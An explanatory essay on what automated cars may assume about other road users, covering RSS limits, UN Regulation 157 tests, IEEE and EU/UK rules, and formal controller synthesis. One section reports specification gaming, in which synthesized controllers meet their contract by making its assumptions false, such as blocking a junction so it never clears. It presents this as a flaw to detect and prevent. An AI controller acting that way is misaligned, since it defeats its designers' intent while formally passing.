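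This is a good answer to what a driver is entitled to assume. If the law doesn't require drivers to allow for braking above 8 metres per second squared, an investigator can decide whether the car behind kept its distance. But the car in front may still be able to brake at 10. Regulators could make the assumption more reliable by also limiting how hard cars brake, and the utopia result depends on drivers respecting such a limit. However, Koopman and colleagues warn that too strict a limit would lengthen stopping distances and cause other crashes, such as single-car crashes. The minimum braking of the car behind is even harder to regulate, because ice on the road can reduce it.

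### Adapting the limits to the road

One alternative to fixed values is to estimate them from observed driving. *SafeCast* (2025) presents a system that predicts how nearby vehicles will move and infers their maximum acceleration and braking from their recorded paths. This is meant to make the predictions more realistic and less cautious. However, most drivers rarely brake hard, so a leader's recent path shows how it usually brakes, not how hard it could brake in an emergency. An estimate of B based on gentle driving would be too low to support a guarantee, because the following distance would be too short if the leader braked hard.

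The right values also depend on what they are used for. *ScenePilot* (2026), which generates difficult situations for testing self-driving software, describes the RSS distances as intentionally conservative. Conservative distances are desirable on the road, but a tester wants to know in which situations a better controller could have avoided a collision. *ScenePilot* therefore uses distances based on the vehicles' physical limits instead.

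*VLM-CASE* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) adapts the limits while the car is driving. Every 2 seconds, a vision-language model, which interprets images and answers in text, processes an image from the front camera. It reports whether the road is dry, wet or snowy, along with the weather, time of day and lighting. A fixed table converts the road surface into an estimate of grip, which sets the available braking in the RSS formula. Poor visibility adds a further margin to the gap. A conventional controller, not the language model, steers and brakes within the limits calculated from the report.

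They tested the system in a simulator by having a leader brake hard to a stop on dry, wet and snowy roads. The adaptive car completed all 54 runs, while the same controller with limits fixed for a dry road and clear visibility completed 81.5 per cent, and only half on snow. In most of its failures, the fixed version braked and steered too hard for the available grip and slid out of its lane, rather than hitting the leader. The test is therefore better evidence for adapting the limits on steering and braking together than for adapting the following distance.

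The guarantee now also depends on the language model's report. After training on simulated images, the model got all four labels right in 98.3 per cent of held-out images from the same simulator, up from 42.5 per cent before. Real roads are more varied, and the model has no label for ice. At 25 metres a second, the car travels 50 metres between reports, so it could reach a slippery patch before the limits change.

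Yang and colleagues adapt the car's own braking to the surface, but their formula keeps the leader's limit fixed. Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 metres a second on snow, where the car behind can accelerate or brake at no more than about 2 metres per second squared. With a half-second response, it needs a gap of 199 metres if the leader might still brake at 8, but only 31 metres if snow limits the leader to 2 as well. The longer gap is right, or close to it, when the leader is on a cleared track and the car behind is not. It will usually seem absurd, though, because snow would limit most leaders too.

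## What do standards and regulations expect a car to foresee?

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues left regulators to choose the limits in RSS. Regulators have so far set only a few, mostly for motorways, where other road users have the fewest ways to surprise a car.

The most detailed expectations of what a car should foresee are in *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which covers automated lane keeping systems. These systems drive a car on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. The person in the driver's seat must take over when the system signals them to.

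The regulation came into force in January 2021, and 57 parties apply it, according to the United Nations treaty list, including the European Union, Japan and the United Kingdom. The 2023 version raised the top speed from 60 to 130 kilometres an hour. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022), a running record of amendments, lists four later supplements on matters such as data recording, magnetic interference and where the car may change lanes. None of them concerns the test for a vehicle that cuts in.

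### Foreseeable and preventable

Under the regulation, an active system "shall not cause any collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable". It must also avoid any collision it can safely avoid without causing another. This second requirement is almost word for word the fifth rule of RSS.

"Foreseeable" limits what other road users may do, so it works as an assumption. "Preventable" is a separate condition, because even a foreseeable act can put the car into an inevitable collision state. For example, drivers cut in every day, but if one does so 3 metres ahead while travelling 15 metres a second slower, the car has a fifth of a second to respond, which is too little for any manoeuvre to prevent a collision.

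The regulation turns these two words into duties for particular situations. The car must avoid hitting a vehicle in front that brakes as hard as it can. The regulation sets a minimum gap for this instead of giving a value for B in the RSS formula. At 60 kilometres an hour, a passenger car must stay at least 1.6 seconds, or 26.7 metres, behind the vehicle in front. If that vehicle brakes at 9.8 metres per second squared, it stops in about 14 metres, so the car behind has about 41 metres to stop. If the car behind brakes at 6 metres per second squared, it needs 23 of those metres for braking, which leaves just over a second to respond. Above 60 kilometres an hour, national traffic rules set the minimum gap.

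### The cut-in test

A driver who pulls into the gap can shorten it to almost nothing, so the regulation has a separate test for this. The car must avoid the collision if three conditions hold:

- The other vehicle is slower than the car and keeps its speed.
- Its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds before the moment of the test, which comes when its front tyre is 0.3 metres past the lane marking.
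- At that moment, the time to collision is more than v_rel/(2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds.

Here v_rel is the closing speed in metres per second, and the time to collision is the gap divided by the closing speed. Multiplying both sides by v_rel gives the condition as a distance:

gap > v_rel²/12 + 0.35 v_rel.

The first term is the distance the car needs to eliminate the closing speed by braking at 6 metres per second squared. The second is how much the gap shrinks during a response time of 0.35 seconds.

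| Closing speed (metres per second) | Time to collision above which the car must avoid a crash | Gap at that moment |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.77 seconds | 3.8 metres |
| 10 | 1.18 seconds | 11.8 metres |
| 20 | 2.02 seconds | 40.3 metres |

Suppose a car is travelling at 30 metres a second when another, doing 20, moves into its lane. If the gap is 12 metres when the other car's tyre reaches the test line, the first car must avoid a collision, but if the gap is 11 metres, it can collide without failing the test. At 11 metres, a car that responded in 0.35 seconds and braked at 6 metres per second squared would reduce the speed difference from 10 metres a second to 3.2 before impact. A car that responded as quickly but braked at 8 would need only 9.8 metres and would avoid the collision. The test therefore sets its threshold for an assumed braking ability, and only the general duty to avoid any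 collision it safely can requires the car with stronger brakes to avoid this one.

The test doesn't cover a driver who cuts in and then brakes hard, because the vehicle cutting in has to keep its speed. The duty towards a braking leader doesn't apply either if the leader has just cut in and left less than the minimum gap. Fraudsters use this manoeuvre to stage rear-end crashes for insurance money. The regulation allows for the possibility that a system may fail to avoid collisions outside the listed conditions, but the system must still try to minimise the risk to everyone involved. It may not switch itself off or unreasonably change its strategy because the situation has become difficult.

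### The competent and careful driver

An annex to the regulation explains how to decide whether a scenario is preventable. Engineers simulate a competent and careful human driver in the scenario, and it counts as preventable if the simulated driver avoids the crash. The annex describes two such drivers, one who only reacts and one who anticipates.

The reacting driver notices a cut-in once the centre of the other vehicle is more than 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane, since vehicles normally wander up to that far. The driver takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. The braking then builds up over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 g, or 7.6 metres per second squared. At a closing speed of 10 metres a second, the gap shrinks by 7.5 metres during the 0.75-second delay, by 5.5 while the braking builds up and by 3.9 at full braking. To avoid a collision, the driver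 needs a gap of about 17 metres after judging the risk.

The cut-in test can demand more than that. Suppose the other vehicle's tyre reaches the test line 0.72 seconds after the reacting driver notices the drift. The driver would need a gap of 13.8 metres at that moment, but the test requires the car to cope with any gap above 11.8 metres, so a car that only matched this driver would fail.

The anticipating driver slows down before the situation is urgent. If another vehicle is moving across into its path, it starts to ease off once the gap falls below

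vτ + v²/2b − w²/2B + 4 metres,

where v is its own speed and w the other vehicle's. This is the RSS distance without the allowance for accelerating during the response time, and with a small margin added. The annex sets the response time τ at 0.75 seconds, comfortable braking b at 4 metres per second squared and the other vehicle's hardest braking B at 7. At 30 metres a second, with the other vehicle doing 20, the driver starts to ease off at about 110 metres and brakes at 4 metres per second squared if the gap falls to 71. It keeps harder braking, up to 6 metres per second squared, for when a collision is close.

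Engineers may take guidance from either simulated driver, so the same cut-in could count as preventable with one and unpreventable with the other. This is awkward because the guidance is meant to settle which crashes a manufacturer must answer for. Both simulated drivers are also better than most people in one respect, because they never get distracted.

### Drivers who break the rules

Foreseeable acts can include unlawful ones, such as speeding. Before changing lanes, a car that detects no vehicle in the next lane must still assume that there is one just beyond the range of its rear sensors, travelling at 30 kilometres an hour over the speed limit or 160 kilometres an hour, whichever is lower. The lane change must not force that vehicle's driver to brake harder than 3 metres per second squared, or bring the two vehicles closer together than the distance the car travels in one second.

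For example, a car changing lanes at 100 kilometres an hour where the limit is 130 has to allow for a car approaching from behind at 160. If the approaching driver starts to brake 0.4 seconds into the lane change, the gap shrinks by 7 metres before the braking and by 46 metres during it. With the one-second margin of 28 metres added, the rear sensors need a range of about 81 metres.

Bozga and Sifakis, by contrast, assumed that other drivers obey the traffic regulations. Because many drivers speed, the UN rule is safer, but it still doesn't cover all lawful driving. On a German autobahn without a speed limit, a driver may legally approach at 200 kilometres an hour. If the self-driving car pulled out 81 metres ahead, that driver would have to brake at about 5.5 metres per second squared to avoid hitting it.

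The rule for pedestrians is similar. Pedestrians are banned from these roads, but a car travelling at up to 60 kilometres an hour must avoid one who crosses in plain view at no more than 5 kilometres an hour. The rule does not cover someone running across, although the car must still try to reduce the risk.

None of these tests depends on what the other person intends. The regulation requires manufacturers to guard against deliberate tampering with the system, but its definition of operational safety covers "reasonably foreseeable misuse/errors" by other road users, and ramming a car on purpose is not an error. The definition therefore seems to cover a deliberate attack only as far as it looks like an ordinary mistake.

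### Naming the assumptions without setting them

UN Regulation No. 157 applies to one kind of system on one kind of road. IEEE 2846, a 2022 standard from the engineering association IEEE, is for designers of any safety model, including RSS. IEEE's *Overview of P2846* (2022) describes the standard's core as a minimum set of assumptions about how other road users may reasonably be expected to move in common driving scenarios. Those road users include pedestrians, cyclists, and both human-driven and computer-driven vehicles.

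The assumptions are limits on physical quantities, such as the highest speed of another road user, its hardest acceleration and braking, its fastest sideways movement and its longest response time. The scenario determines which of these a model must include. For instance, a model of one car following another must include a limit on how hard the car in front may brake.

The IEEE working group observes that human drivers form such expectations through daily experience with others on the road. A designer has to write them down, and the standard provides a checklist of what to include but not the numbers. Its stated aim is to make cars safer without constraining them unnecessarily, and the braking calculations by Koopman and colleagues showed that no single set of numbers could do that everywhere.

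A companion document, IEEE 3321 (2024), offers ways to choose values for a given scenario, update them as the scenario unfolds and check them against the safety model's output, but the designer still makes the decision. Two manufacturers could both follow IEEE 2846 while one assumed that leaders brake at up to 6 metres per second squared and the other assumed 8. In the earlier example at 30 metres a second, their cars would keep gaps of 64 and 83 metres. The standard usefully prevents either manufacturer from leaving the leader's braking out of the model, but a buyer or a court can't use it to determine which gap is long enough.

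ISO 34502, a 2022 international standard for scenario-based testing of automated cars, offers a more empirical method. Engineers record how people cut in or brake and treat the range that covers nearly all of this behaviour as foreseeable. They then use a model of a competent driver to find which scenarios within that range are preventable. Somebody must still decide how much of the observed behaviour the range should cover, and some drivers will still behave in ways that fall outside it.

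### Europe, Britain and the new UN rules

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) is also in force, in a version last consolidated in March 2026. The original text covers fully automated vehicles that work in a set area, drive a fixed route between hubs or park themselves. Manufacturers must show that these vehicles pose no unreasonable risk. The regulation defines unreasonable risk as more overall risk than a manually driven vehicle would pose in comparable conditions.

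UN Regulation No. 157 has a similar definition, but compares the system with a "competently and carefully driven" vehicle. Read literally, the EU definition is less demanding, since manual driving includes driving by people who are tired or drunk. Both definitions concern overall risk, so a car could meet them while causing a few crashes that any careful driver would have avoided, as long as it avoided enough others. The rule against foreseeable and preventable collisions is stricter in this respect, because it applies to each collision separately.

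The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to publish a statement of safety principles, which should aim to make automated vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and to make the roads of Great Britain safer than they would be without them. Automated cars that replaced careful drivers and were exactly as safe would achieve the first aim but not the second. The Act doesn't specify a careful and competent driver's reaction time or braking force, so the principles and the approval rules have to make the standard precise. In 2025, the government said it planned to bring the Act fully into effect in the second half of 2027.

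The newest rules are meant for automated driving in general. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a UN forum on vehicle standards adopted them in June 2026. They come in two forms because countries belong to two different treaties. One is a UN regulation, provisionally numbered 185, for countries that recognise each other's vehicle approvals. According to a United Nations notification (2026) dated 30 July, the regulation will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of those countries object within six months, so it can't take effect before the end of January 2027.

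The other is a global technical regulation, which also suits countries such as the United States that approve vehicles differently. Each country has to put it into its own law, according to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). In the draft that Sidley quotes, the system's driving "shall not cause a collision", and the system must aim to reduce the severity of any collision it can't avoid. The draft contains no numerical performance requirements, so it has no counterpart to the cut-in test.

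| Text | Status in late 2026 | Reckless or deliberately harmful drivers | If the car can't avoid a crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 157 | In force | The tests depend on how the other vehicle moves, not on intent | It must still try to minimise the risk |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | In force | The definitions cover foreseeable errors by others and some very rare conditions, but don't mention intent | Its emergency operation must mitigate harm to people and property |
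| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Law, but not yet fully in effect | No specific rule; the principles and approval rules must deal with them | No specific rule in the Act |
| New UN rules on automated driving | Adopted by the forum, but not yet in force | The car must not cause a collision | It must aim to make the crash less severe |

When another driver is reckless, it can be hard to say whether a self-driving car caused a collision. If the driver rams the car while it waits at a red light, the car hasn't caused the collision. But if the driver cuts in and the car could easily have braked, it is less clear whether failing to brake counts as a cause. The two-part rule in UN Regulation No. 157 avoids this difficulty by adding a duty to avoid collisions no matter who starts them.

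The EU definition of critical scenarios includes "unexpected conditions with an exceptionally low probability of occurrence", so a manufacturer can't dismiss reckless driving just because it is rare. Zhao and colleagues report that German law similarly requires a car's accident prevention system to be designed both to avoid damage and to reduce it.

Experts are also discussing whether animals should count as road users. GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) records a proposal from the group Sentient Futures to include them in the definition. The draft already listed animal behaviour in as much detail as that of pedestrians and cyclists, but some experts asked whether the new definition would require cars to respond to insects. The experts agreed to look at the proposal again in July.

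### The case against a human benchmark

A benchmark based on human drivers can class a crash as unpreventable even when a machine could avoid it. In the cut-in example, the reacting driver needed 17 metres after judging the risk, largely because of the 0.75-second delay before braking. A machine with the same brakes and a delay of 0.1 seconds would need only 10.5 metres. If the gap is 14 metres, the machine has room to stop, but the crash still counts as unpreventable. UN Regulation No. 157 expects lane keeping systems to prevent some crashes that are "unpreventable" by human standards.

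Regulations keep the competent human driver as a minimum benchmark. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes the new UN rules as setting such a minimum, and according to S&P Global's *UN forum adopts global safety framework for automated driving systems*, a system must match or exceed a competent human driver. A simulated driver also gives approval authorities a threshold they can calculate. Its reaction delay and braking don't depend on which sensors a manufacturer has chosen, so the threshold is the same for every manufacturer.

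If the threshold depended on what each car could do, a manufacturer that fitted better sensors would be answerable for more crashes than a competitor that hadn't, which would give manufacturers a reason not to fit them. Regulators could instead base the threshold on the best system on sale, but they would have to revise it every time somebody improved on that system.

This justifies using a human driver as the standard for deciding which cars may go on sale, but it is a much weaker reason to excuse a crash that the car had room to avoid. UN Regulation No. 157 requires the car to avoid that crash too, but gives no numerical test for this general duty. Approval authorities have to rely on the manufacturer's documents, backed by spot checks and tests. The manufacturer remains responsible for the vehicle's safety after approval.

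The new UN rules go further in this direction. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's representative told the forum that the rules depend more on the manufacturer's safety management, written safety case and on-road monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests. Monitoring could reveal crashes that a careful human would not have avoided but the car should have. Relying on it could also let a weak system onto the road before anyone found the weakness. A proposed amendment recorded in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026) would exempt lane keeping systems approved under the new regulation from No. 157, and so from its cut-in test. How to assess a system against a competent and careful driver is still undecided. A UN working group is due to discuss the question in The Hague in December 2026, according to an agenda listed by GlobalAutoRegs.

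## What happens when the assumption is false?

Some drivers will brake harder or cut in more sharply than any standard allows for. A contract of the form A ⇒ G then requires nothing of the car. But the car is still moving, and its next action can determine whether there is a collision and how severe it is.

In the gap game, suppose the car and the leader are travelling at speed 2 with a gap of 1, and the contract assumes that the leader slows by at most 1 a step. The leader then runs into a stationary lorry and stops immediately. The car hits the leader at speed 1 if it slows to 1, or at speed 2, with four times the energy, if it doesn't slow. Either response meets the specification, because the leader broke the assumption.

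A synthesis tool could produce a controller that brakes when the lead car breaks the assumption, or one that does not. In GR(1) synthesis, the environment moves first in each step, so the controller can already detect the violation when it responds. Nothing in the specification then favours braking, and the tool may choose whichever response makes the controller smaller.

The exemption also never expires. Suppose the leader stops dead when the gap is 8, which leaves the car plenty of room, and then drives on normally. The assumption was that the leader *never* slows by more than 1 in a step, so this one stop makes it false for the whole run, and the car would still meet its contract if it drove into the leader an hour later.

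Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues (2014), in *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis*, give the example of a flight control system that must work correctly as long as fewer than 100 planes arrive at once. If a 101st plane arrives, a system built strictly to this specification might stop serving every plane. It would be better to ignore the extra plane or respond a little more slowly. The table shows how they would change the scores given to outcomes. Only the order of the scores matters.

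| Outcome | Score under A ⇒ G | Score that also rewards keeping the guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| A holds and G holds | 1 | 2 |
| A holds and G fails | 0 | 0 |
| A fails and G holds | 1 | 2 |
| A fails and G fails | 1 | 1 |

### Controllers that make their own assumptions false

If a false assumption releases the controller from its guarantee, the controller can satisfy the specification by making the assumption false. Bloem and colleagues compare this to a coach who promises the team's owners a win, provided no player gets hurt during the match. The coach can keep the promise by winning or by injuring a player.

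A self-driving car could do something similar at a junction. Suppose its contract requires it to cross eventually, on the assumption that the crossing traffic clears the junction again and again. The car could pull forward and stop where it blocks the crossing traffic's way out. The junction then never clears, so the assumption is false and the car meets its contract without ever crossing.

The car can exploit a contract this way only if it has some influence over the assumption. Other drivers can stay below a top speed V whatever the car does, so a contract that assumes only this limit can't be exploited in the same way. Bloem and colleagues describe a test that checks whether the environment could satisfy the assumptions against every possible controller. The speed limit passes this test, but the clear junction fails it. They consider the test rather strong, and it would reject many useful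 assumptions, since traffic often flows only if everyone, including the car, leaves room for others.

GR(1) tools already prevent some of this behaviour. They usually require the controller to keep its invariant guarantees as long as the environment has kept its invariant assumptions, so a car can't collide with something now and be excused because the junction stays blocked later. But this requirement doesn't protect the promise to get across, because that promise has no deadline and so is never broken at a definite moment.

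Engineers can test whether a specification lets a controller win by preventing the environment from meeting its assumptions. They keep the assumptions, drop the controller's other requirements, replace its progress guarantee with "false", and run synthesis again. Because no controller can achieve "false", any winning controller the tool finds can win only by blocking the assumptions. Conner, Luzier and colleagues (2026), in *Realizability Is Not Enough*, include this check in their software for building robot supervisors, which are programs that choose a robot's next action when the last one succeeds or fails.

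They also examine the finished controllers, because a realizable specification can still produce a controller that never completes its task. Their trials covered a coffee maker, a river-crossing puzzle, a simulated logistics task and a quadcopter. They compared two ways of writing the progress requirements for actions that may fail and need repeating. One of these, combined with a memory of unfinished actions, could produce controllers that met the specification but entered cycles from which they could never reach the goal. An auditing program now searches each controller for such cycles and for deadlocks, and the software won't install a controller that has either.

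The trials show that the problem arises in ordinary engineering work, with specifications meant to produce useful behaviour. None of these tasks involved traffic, so the trials don't show how often it would occur in a driving specification.

An audit rejects a bad controller after the tool has built it, whereas environmentally friendly GR(1) synthesis, a method from Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck, aims to avoid building one. The "environment" here is the other traffic. Conner and colleagues explain that the method leaves a way for the assumptions to hold as the car drives on. At the junction, the crossing traffic must always have some way to clear the junction, so the car can't stop across the exit but can wait at the line. If the crossing drivers then refuse to move, they have broken the assumption and the car is excused.

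Bloem and colleagues also describe a weaker requirement, which lets a controller force a violation of the assumption only if no other controller could have kept the guarantee without doing so.

### Proofs that rely on a helpful obstacle

A hand-written model can contain the same mistake. Selvaraj, Krook and colleagues (2022), in *On How to Not Prove Faulty Controllers Safe in Differential Dynamic Logic*, study a car that must stop for stationary obstacles. No controller could avoid an obstacle that appeared directly in front of a moving car, so their model assumes the obstacle is always far enough away for the car to stop. In each cycle, the model may place the obstacle anywhere that meets this condition.

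The example has a faulty safety controller. It checks that the car can't reach the obstacle within one cycle, even at full acceleration, but not that the car can stop afterwards. Suppose the car is at rest with the obstacle 1 metre ahead. A cycle lasts 1 second, and the car can accelerate at up to 2 metres per second squared and brake at 3. It could cover at most 1 metre in the next second, so the check allows it to accelerate.

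The car starts from rest, 1 metre from an obstacle, and accelerates at 1.8 metres per second squared. After one second, it has moved 0.9 metres and is travelling at 1.8 metres a second. It needs 0.54 metres to stop but has only 0.1 metres left, so on a real road it would hit the obstacle. But in the model, the obstacle must always be far enough away for the car to stop, so it jumps at least 0.44 metres further away. The theorem prover KeYmaera X accepted a proof that this controller is safe.

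The assumption looked harmless because it excluded only hopeless situations. But the controller could create those situations itself, and the model then removed them.

Selvaraj and colleagues prevent this with an extra condition on the proof's invariant. In every state the invariant allows, the model must also allow the obstacle to stay where it is. The faulty proof's invariant, "the car has not passed the obstacle", fails this condition because it is still true when the car is 0.1 metres away and can't stop. A stronger invariant, "the car can still stop before the obstacle", satisfies the condition, but the faulty controller doesn't preserve it, so the proof correctly fails. A corrected controller adds the stopping distance to its check. It would let the car in the example accelerate only if there were at least about 1.67 metres of room.

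Assumptions can also make a safety controller unnecessary in the model. In one model, the assumptions about the car's main driving software were so strong that the car stayed safe whatever the safety controller did. Engineers can test for this by deleting the safety controller from the model and repeating the proof. If the proof still succeeds, the original proof wasn't evidence that the controller works.

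### What should the car do after someone else's mistake?

Other drivers will violate the assumption even if the car never causes them to. Bloem and colleagues propose four goals for a controller, and the usual form of synthesis ensures only the first.

| Goal | What the controller should do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Be correct | Keep the guarantee whenever the assumption holds | Never hit a leader that slows by at most 1 a step |
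| Don't be lazy | Keep the guarantee after a violation too, if that is still possible | Stop behind a leader that stops dead with a gap of 8 |
| Never give up | Try to succeed even if the worst behaviour of the environment would defeat every strategy | At speed 2 with a gap of 1 behind a stationary leader, brake in case the leader moves off |
| Cooperate | Let the environment satisfy the assumption, or help it to | Keep the way out of a junction clear |

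Several methods produce controllers that limit breaches of the guarantee when the assumption is false. One produces a controller that tolerates up to k violations of the assumption at a time, provided that it then has a long enough period without violations to recover. Another is designed to ensure that a small violation causes only a small breach of the guarantee, which requires a way to measure both, such as counting the steps in which each is broken.

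In driving, small violations of an assumption can have large effects. In the RSS example at 30 metres a second, the car assumed the leader would brake at no more than 8 metres per second squared. When the leader braked at 9, the car hit it at about 7 metres a second. If the leader brakes at only 8.1, the impact speed can still be about 2.4 metres a second, so a tenth of the excess braking produces a third of the impact speed. An extra metre of gap would prevent this second collision.

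*Cooperative Reactive Synthesis* (Bloem, Ehlers and Könighofer, 2015) presents an algorithm designed to meet all four goals. It uses a hierarchy based on how much a controller can achieve alone and how much it needs from the environment. At the highest level, the controller can enforce both the assumption A and the guarantee G. At a middle level, it satisfies A ⇒ G and always leaves the environment a chance to satisfy A, like the car that waits at the line. At a lower level, the controller can't ensure A ⇒ G, but whatever has happened so far, it and the environment could still cooperate to satisfy both A and G.

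The levels come from combining seven basic requirements. Of the 128 possible combinations, only 14 remain after removing logically equivalent duplicates and the combination that requires nothing. The algorithm builds a controller that achieves the highest possible level and switches to a higher one if the environment's behaviour allows it. The worst-case running time is doubly exponential in the length of the specification, which is no worse than ordinary synthesis from full LTL but much worse than synthesis from GR(1).

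This works better for promises of progress than for collision avoidance, because a car stuck at a junction may still get across later, but a collision can't be undone. If another driver can force a collision, no controller can satisfy the requirement that a collision-free run always remain possible. The levels are also all-or-nothing, so they don't distinguish a collision at speed 1 from one at speed 2.

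### Choosing between strategies when none can win

Even when the car can't be sure of avoiding a collision, its choice of strategy can still matter. In the gap game, a car that brakes as hard as possible has at least as large a gap as one that doesn't, however the leader moves. For instance, if both vehicles are at speed 2 with a gap of 1 and the leader slows to 1, braking avoids a collision, while staying at speed 2 causes one. If the leader stops dead, the car collides either way, but at a lower speed if it brakes.

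Hard braking is therefore a dominant strategy for avoiding collisions in this game, meaning that it does at least as well as any alternative, whatever the environment does. This requires no assumption about the leader, but it does not guarantee that the car will avoid a collision. If a lorry were close behind, hard braking would no longer be dominant, because it could cause a collision that the car would have avoided by holding its speed.

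Damm and Finkbeiner, in *Does It Pay to Extend the Perimeter of a World Model?*, call this kind of comparison remorse-free dominance. A driver who looks back at what happened should have no reason to wish for a different strategy. Their example is a driver assistance system on a road with two lanes in the same direction. The system's main objective is to keep the car safe, and its second is to avoid braking. An obstacle may appear ahead, which triggers a warning, and a tyre may suddenly fail.

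The comparison covers three strategies: never brake, brake only on a warning, and always brake. None can guarantee safety, because an obstacle followed by tyre damage can cause a crash under all three. The results below are for a model with lanes, in which a warning means the obstacle is in the car's own lane.

| What happens | Never brake | Brake only on a warning | Brake all the time |
|---|---|---|---|
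| No obstacle in the car's lane | Safe, without braking | Safe, without braking | Safe, but brakes needlessly |
| Obstacle in the car's lane, sound tyres | Crash | Safe, after braking | Safe, after braking |
| Obstacle in the car's lane, tyre failure | Crash | Crash | Crash |

Braking only on a warning is at least as good as the other strategies in every row, so it is dominant. In the last row, the car that never brakes achieves the second objective, but this doesn't count in its favour because an objective matters only if the car has achieved every more important one.

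The argument breaks down in a simpler model without lanes, where a warning means only that there is an obstacle somewhere ahead. If the car doesn't brake, it may crash or pass safely, and the model doesn't determine which. The driver could regret not braking, or could brake and then find that the obstacle was in the other lane. Adding lanes resolves this. Such detail is worth including if it reveals a dominant strategy that the simpler model couldn't identify.

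Damm and Finkbeiner's formal definition is more lenient than this explanation. It requires each possible outcome of the preferred strategy to be at least as good as *some* possible outcome of the alternative. Under a literal reading of the definition, braking on a warning already dominates never braking in the simpler model, because stopping needlessly is better than a possible crash. This preference for caution is sensible for a car, but it doesn't guarantee that the driver will never regret braking.

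Often there is no dominant strategy. When the van straddling two lanes was about to pull over, going left was correct in one case and going right in the other, so neither strategy was dominant. Best-effort synthesis sets a lower standard. It rejects a strategy only if some alternative does at least as well against every behaviour of the environment and better against at least one, so it accepts both going left and going right.

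If the controller has finitely many strategies, at least one is best-effort, meaning that no other strategy beats it. The designer can start from any strategy and keep switching to one that beats it, and this must end because no strategy can come up twice. If a dominant strategy exists, every best-effort strategy does as well as the dominant one. In the gap game, best effort rules out staying at speed 2 when braking would help. In the van example, it leaves the choice open, and the designer would need information about which way vans usually go.

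### The duty to avoid other people's crashes

RSS also requires a car to respond to other drivers' mistakes. Under its fifth rule, anyone who can avoid a crash without causing another must do so. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues make this a formal duty that applies when the situation is dangerous, the other driver hasn't responded properly and a legal evasive manoeuvre exists.

For example, suppose a car in the next lane drifts towards the self-driving car and keeps drifting. The self-driving car's basic duty is only to avoid moving sideways towards the other car, which won't prevent the collision. The fifth rule therefore requires it to brake, move away or do both, if it can do so legally. A manoeuvre is legal if it meets these conditions:

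- It avoids a collision if the other driver carries on as before.
- It brings the two cars back to a safe distance by the end.
- It begins in a way that respects the car's basic duties to all other road users.
- It stays within the RSS limits on braking, acceleration and sideways acceleration.

The condition about other road users prevents the car from swerving into an occupied lane. It also keeps the evasive duty from contradicting the basic rules, so the "utopia" proof still holds. The rule can prevent many crashes, but it can't guarantee that it will prevent any particular one, because it relies on a very simple prediction of what the other driver will do. If that driver notices the danger and swerves in the same direction as the self-driving car, the two vehicles may still collide.

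The limits on braking and acceleration restrict the duty further. If the RSS braking limit is 8 metres per second squared, a car that can brake at 10 has no duty to brake that hard, even if doing so would prevent a crash and the road behind is empty. The limit makes sense when another car is following, because that car relies on it, but when nobody is behind, it only weakens the duty.

The rule can also take effect too late. Suppose the self-driving car is stopped on an otherwise empty road, and a driver who isn't looking approaches from behind at 20 metres a second. Under the earlier illustrative limits, the situation becomes dangerous when the other car is 68 metres away. RSS allows that driver half a second to respond, so the driver hasn't broken any rule until the gap is 58 metres.

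The standing car needs about 67 metres to escape by accelerating at 3 metres per second squared, the RSS limit in this example. At 58 metres it has no legal way to escape straight ahead, so the evasive duty doesn't apply unless the car can steer out of the way. If it had set off as soon as the situation became dangerous, it would have escaped with about 1.5 metres to spare. A car that could accelerate at 5 metres per second squared would need only 40 metres and could still escape after waiting, but the duty doesn't require acceleration above the limit.

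Setting off earlier would often be a mistake, because most drivers approaching a stationary car do brake. A rule that made the car jump forward each time could cause new crashes. The half-second wait is a reasonable way to avoid this, though it means a car can follow RSS exactly and still be in a collision it could have avoided.

Communication between cars could prevent some of these conflicts. *Dynamic Conflict Resolution Using Justification Based Reasoning* (Damm, Fränzle and colleagues, 2019) considers a car heading towards an obstacle while another approaches from behind in the next lane. The first car's radar indicates that the other car is fast, but its lidar, a laser sensor, indicates that the other car is slow. The first car may be unable to find a strategy that achieves its goals in both cases.

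The car can then ask the other car for its speed and, if necessary, its plans and goals. As a last resort, the two cars negotiate which goals to give up. In the example, both keep the goal of avoiding a collision, and the first car gives up its goal of changing lanes immediately. This could work well between cooperative automated cars, but a driver who has just ignored the rules is less likely to answer.

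### Repairing the specification afterwards

A violation also shows the designers that their assumption was wrong. *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation* (Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel, 2026) describes a method that uses a recorded violation to revise the specification. The method weakens the assumption to allow what happened, and then weakens the guarantees only if no controller could otherwise keep them.

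One example is a pump in a coal mine. It must run when the water is high and must be off when there is methane, because running it then could cause an explosion. The specification assumes that high water and methane never occur together. When they do, the two guarantees conflict.

The simplest repair is to delete the false assumption and then one of the guarantees. Without the methane rule, the resulting controller runs the pump all the time, and without the water rule, it never runs the pump. A better repair is to change the water rule to "run the pump when the water is high and there is no methane". The pump then behaves as before except when high water and methane occur together, which the original specification had assumed would never happen.

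The method can weaken a rule in three ways:

- It can make the rule apply in fewer situations, as in the mine.
- It can add another acceptable outcome.
- It can replace "immediately" with "eventually".

If no weakening of the assumption makes the original guarantees realizable, the algorithm looks for a way the environment could defeat every controller. It then weakens the guarantees so that this sequence of events no longer counts as a failure, and repeats the process until some controller can meet the specification.

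The gap game shows how such a repair could work for a car. If the leader brakes too hard, the designers can delete the assumption about braking. The specification is still realizable, but the car has to keep a gap of 2 whenever it travels at speed 2. If the leader reverses, deleting the assumption that it never reverses makes the collision guarantee unrealizable. The designers could then weaken the guarantee from "the gap stays at 1 or more" to "the gap stays at 1 or more whenever the car is moving", which is called passive safety.

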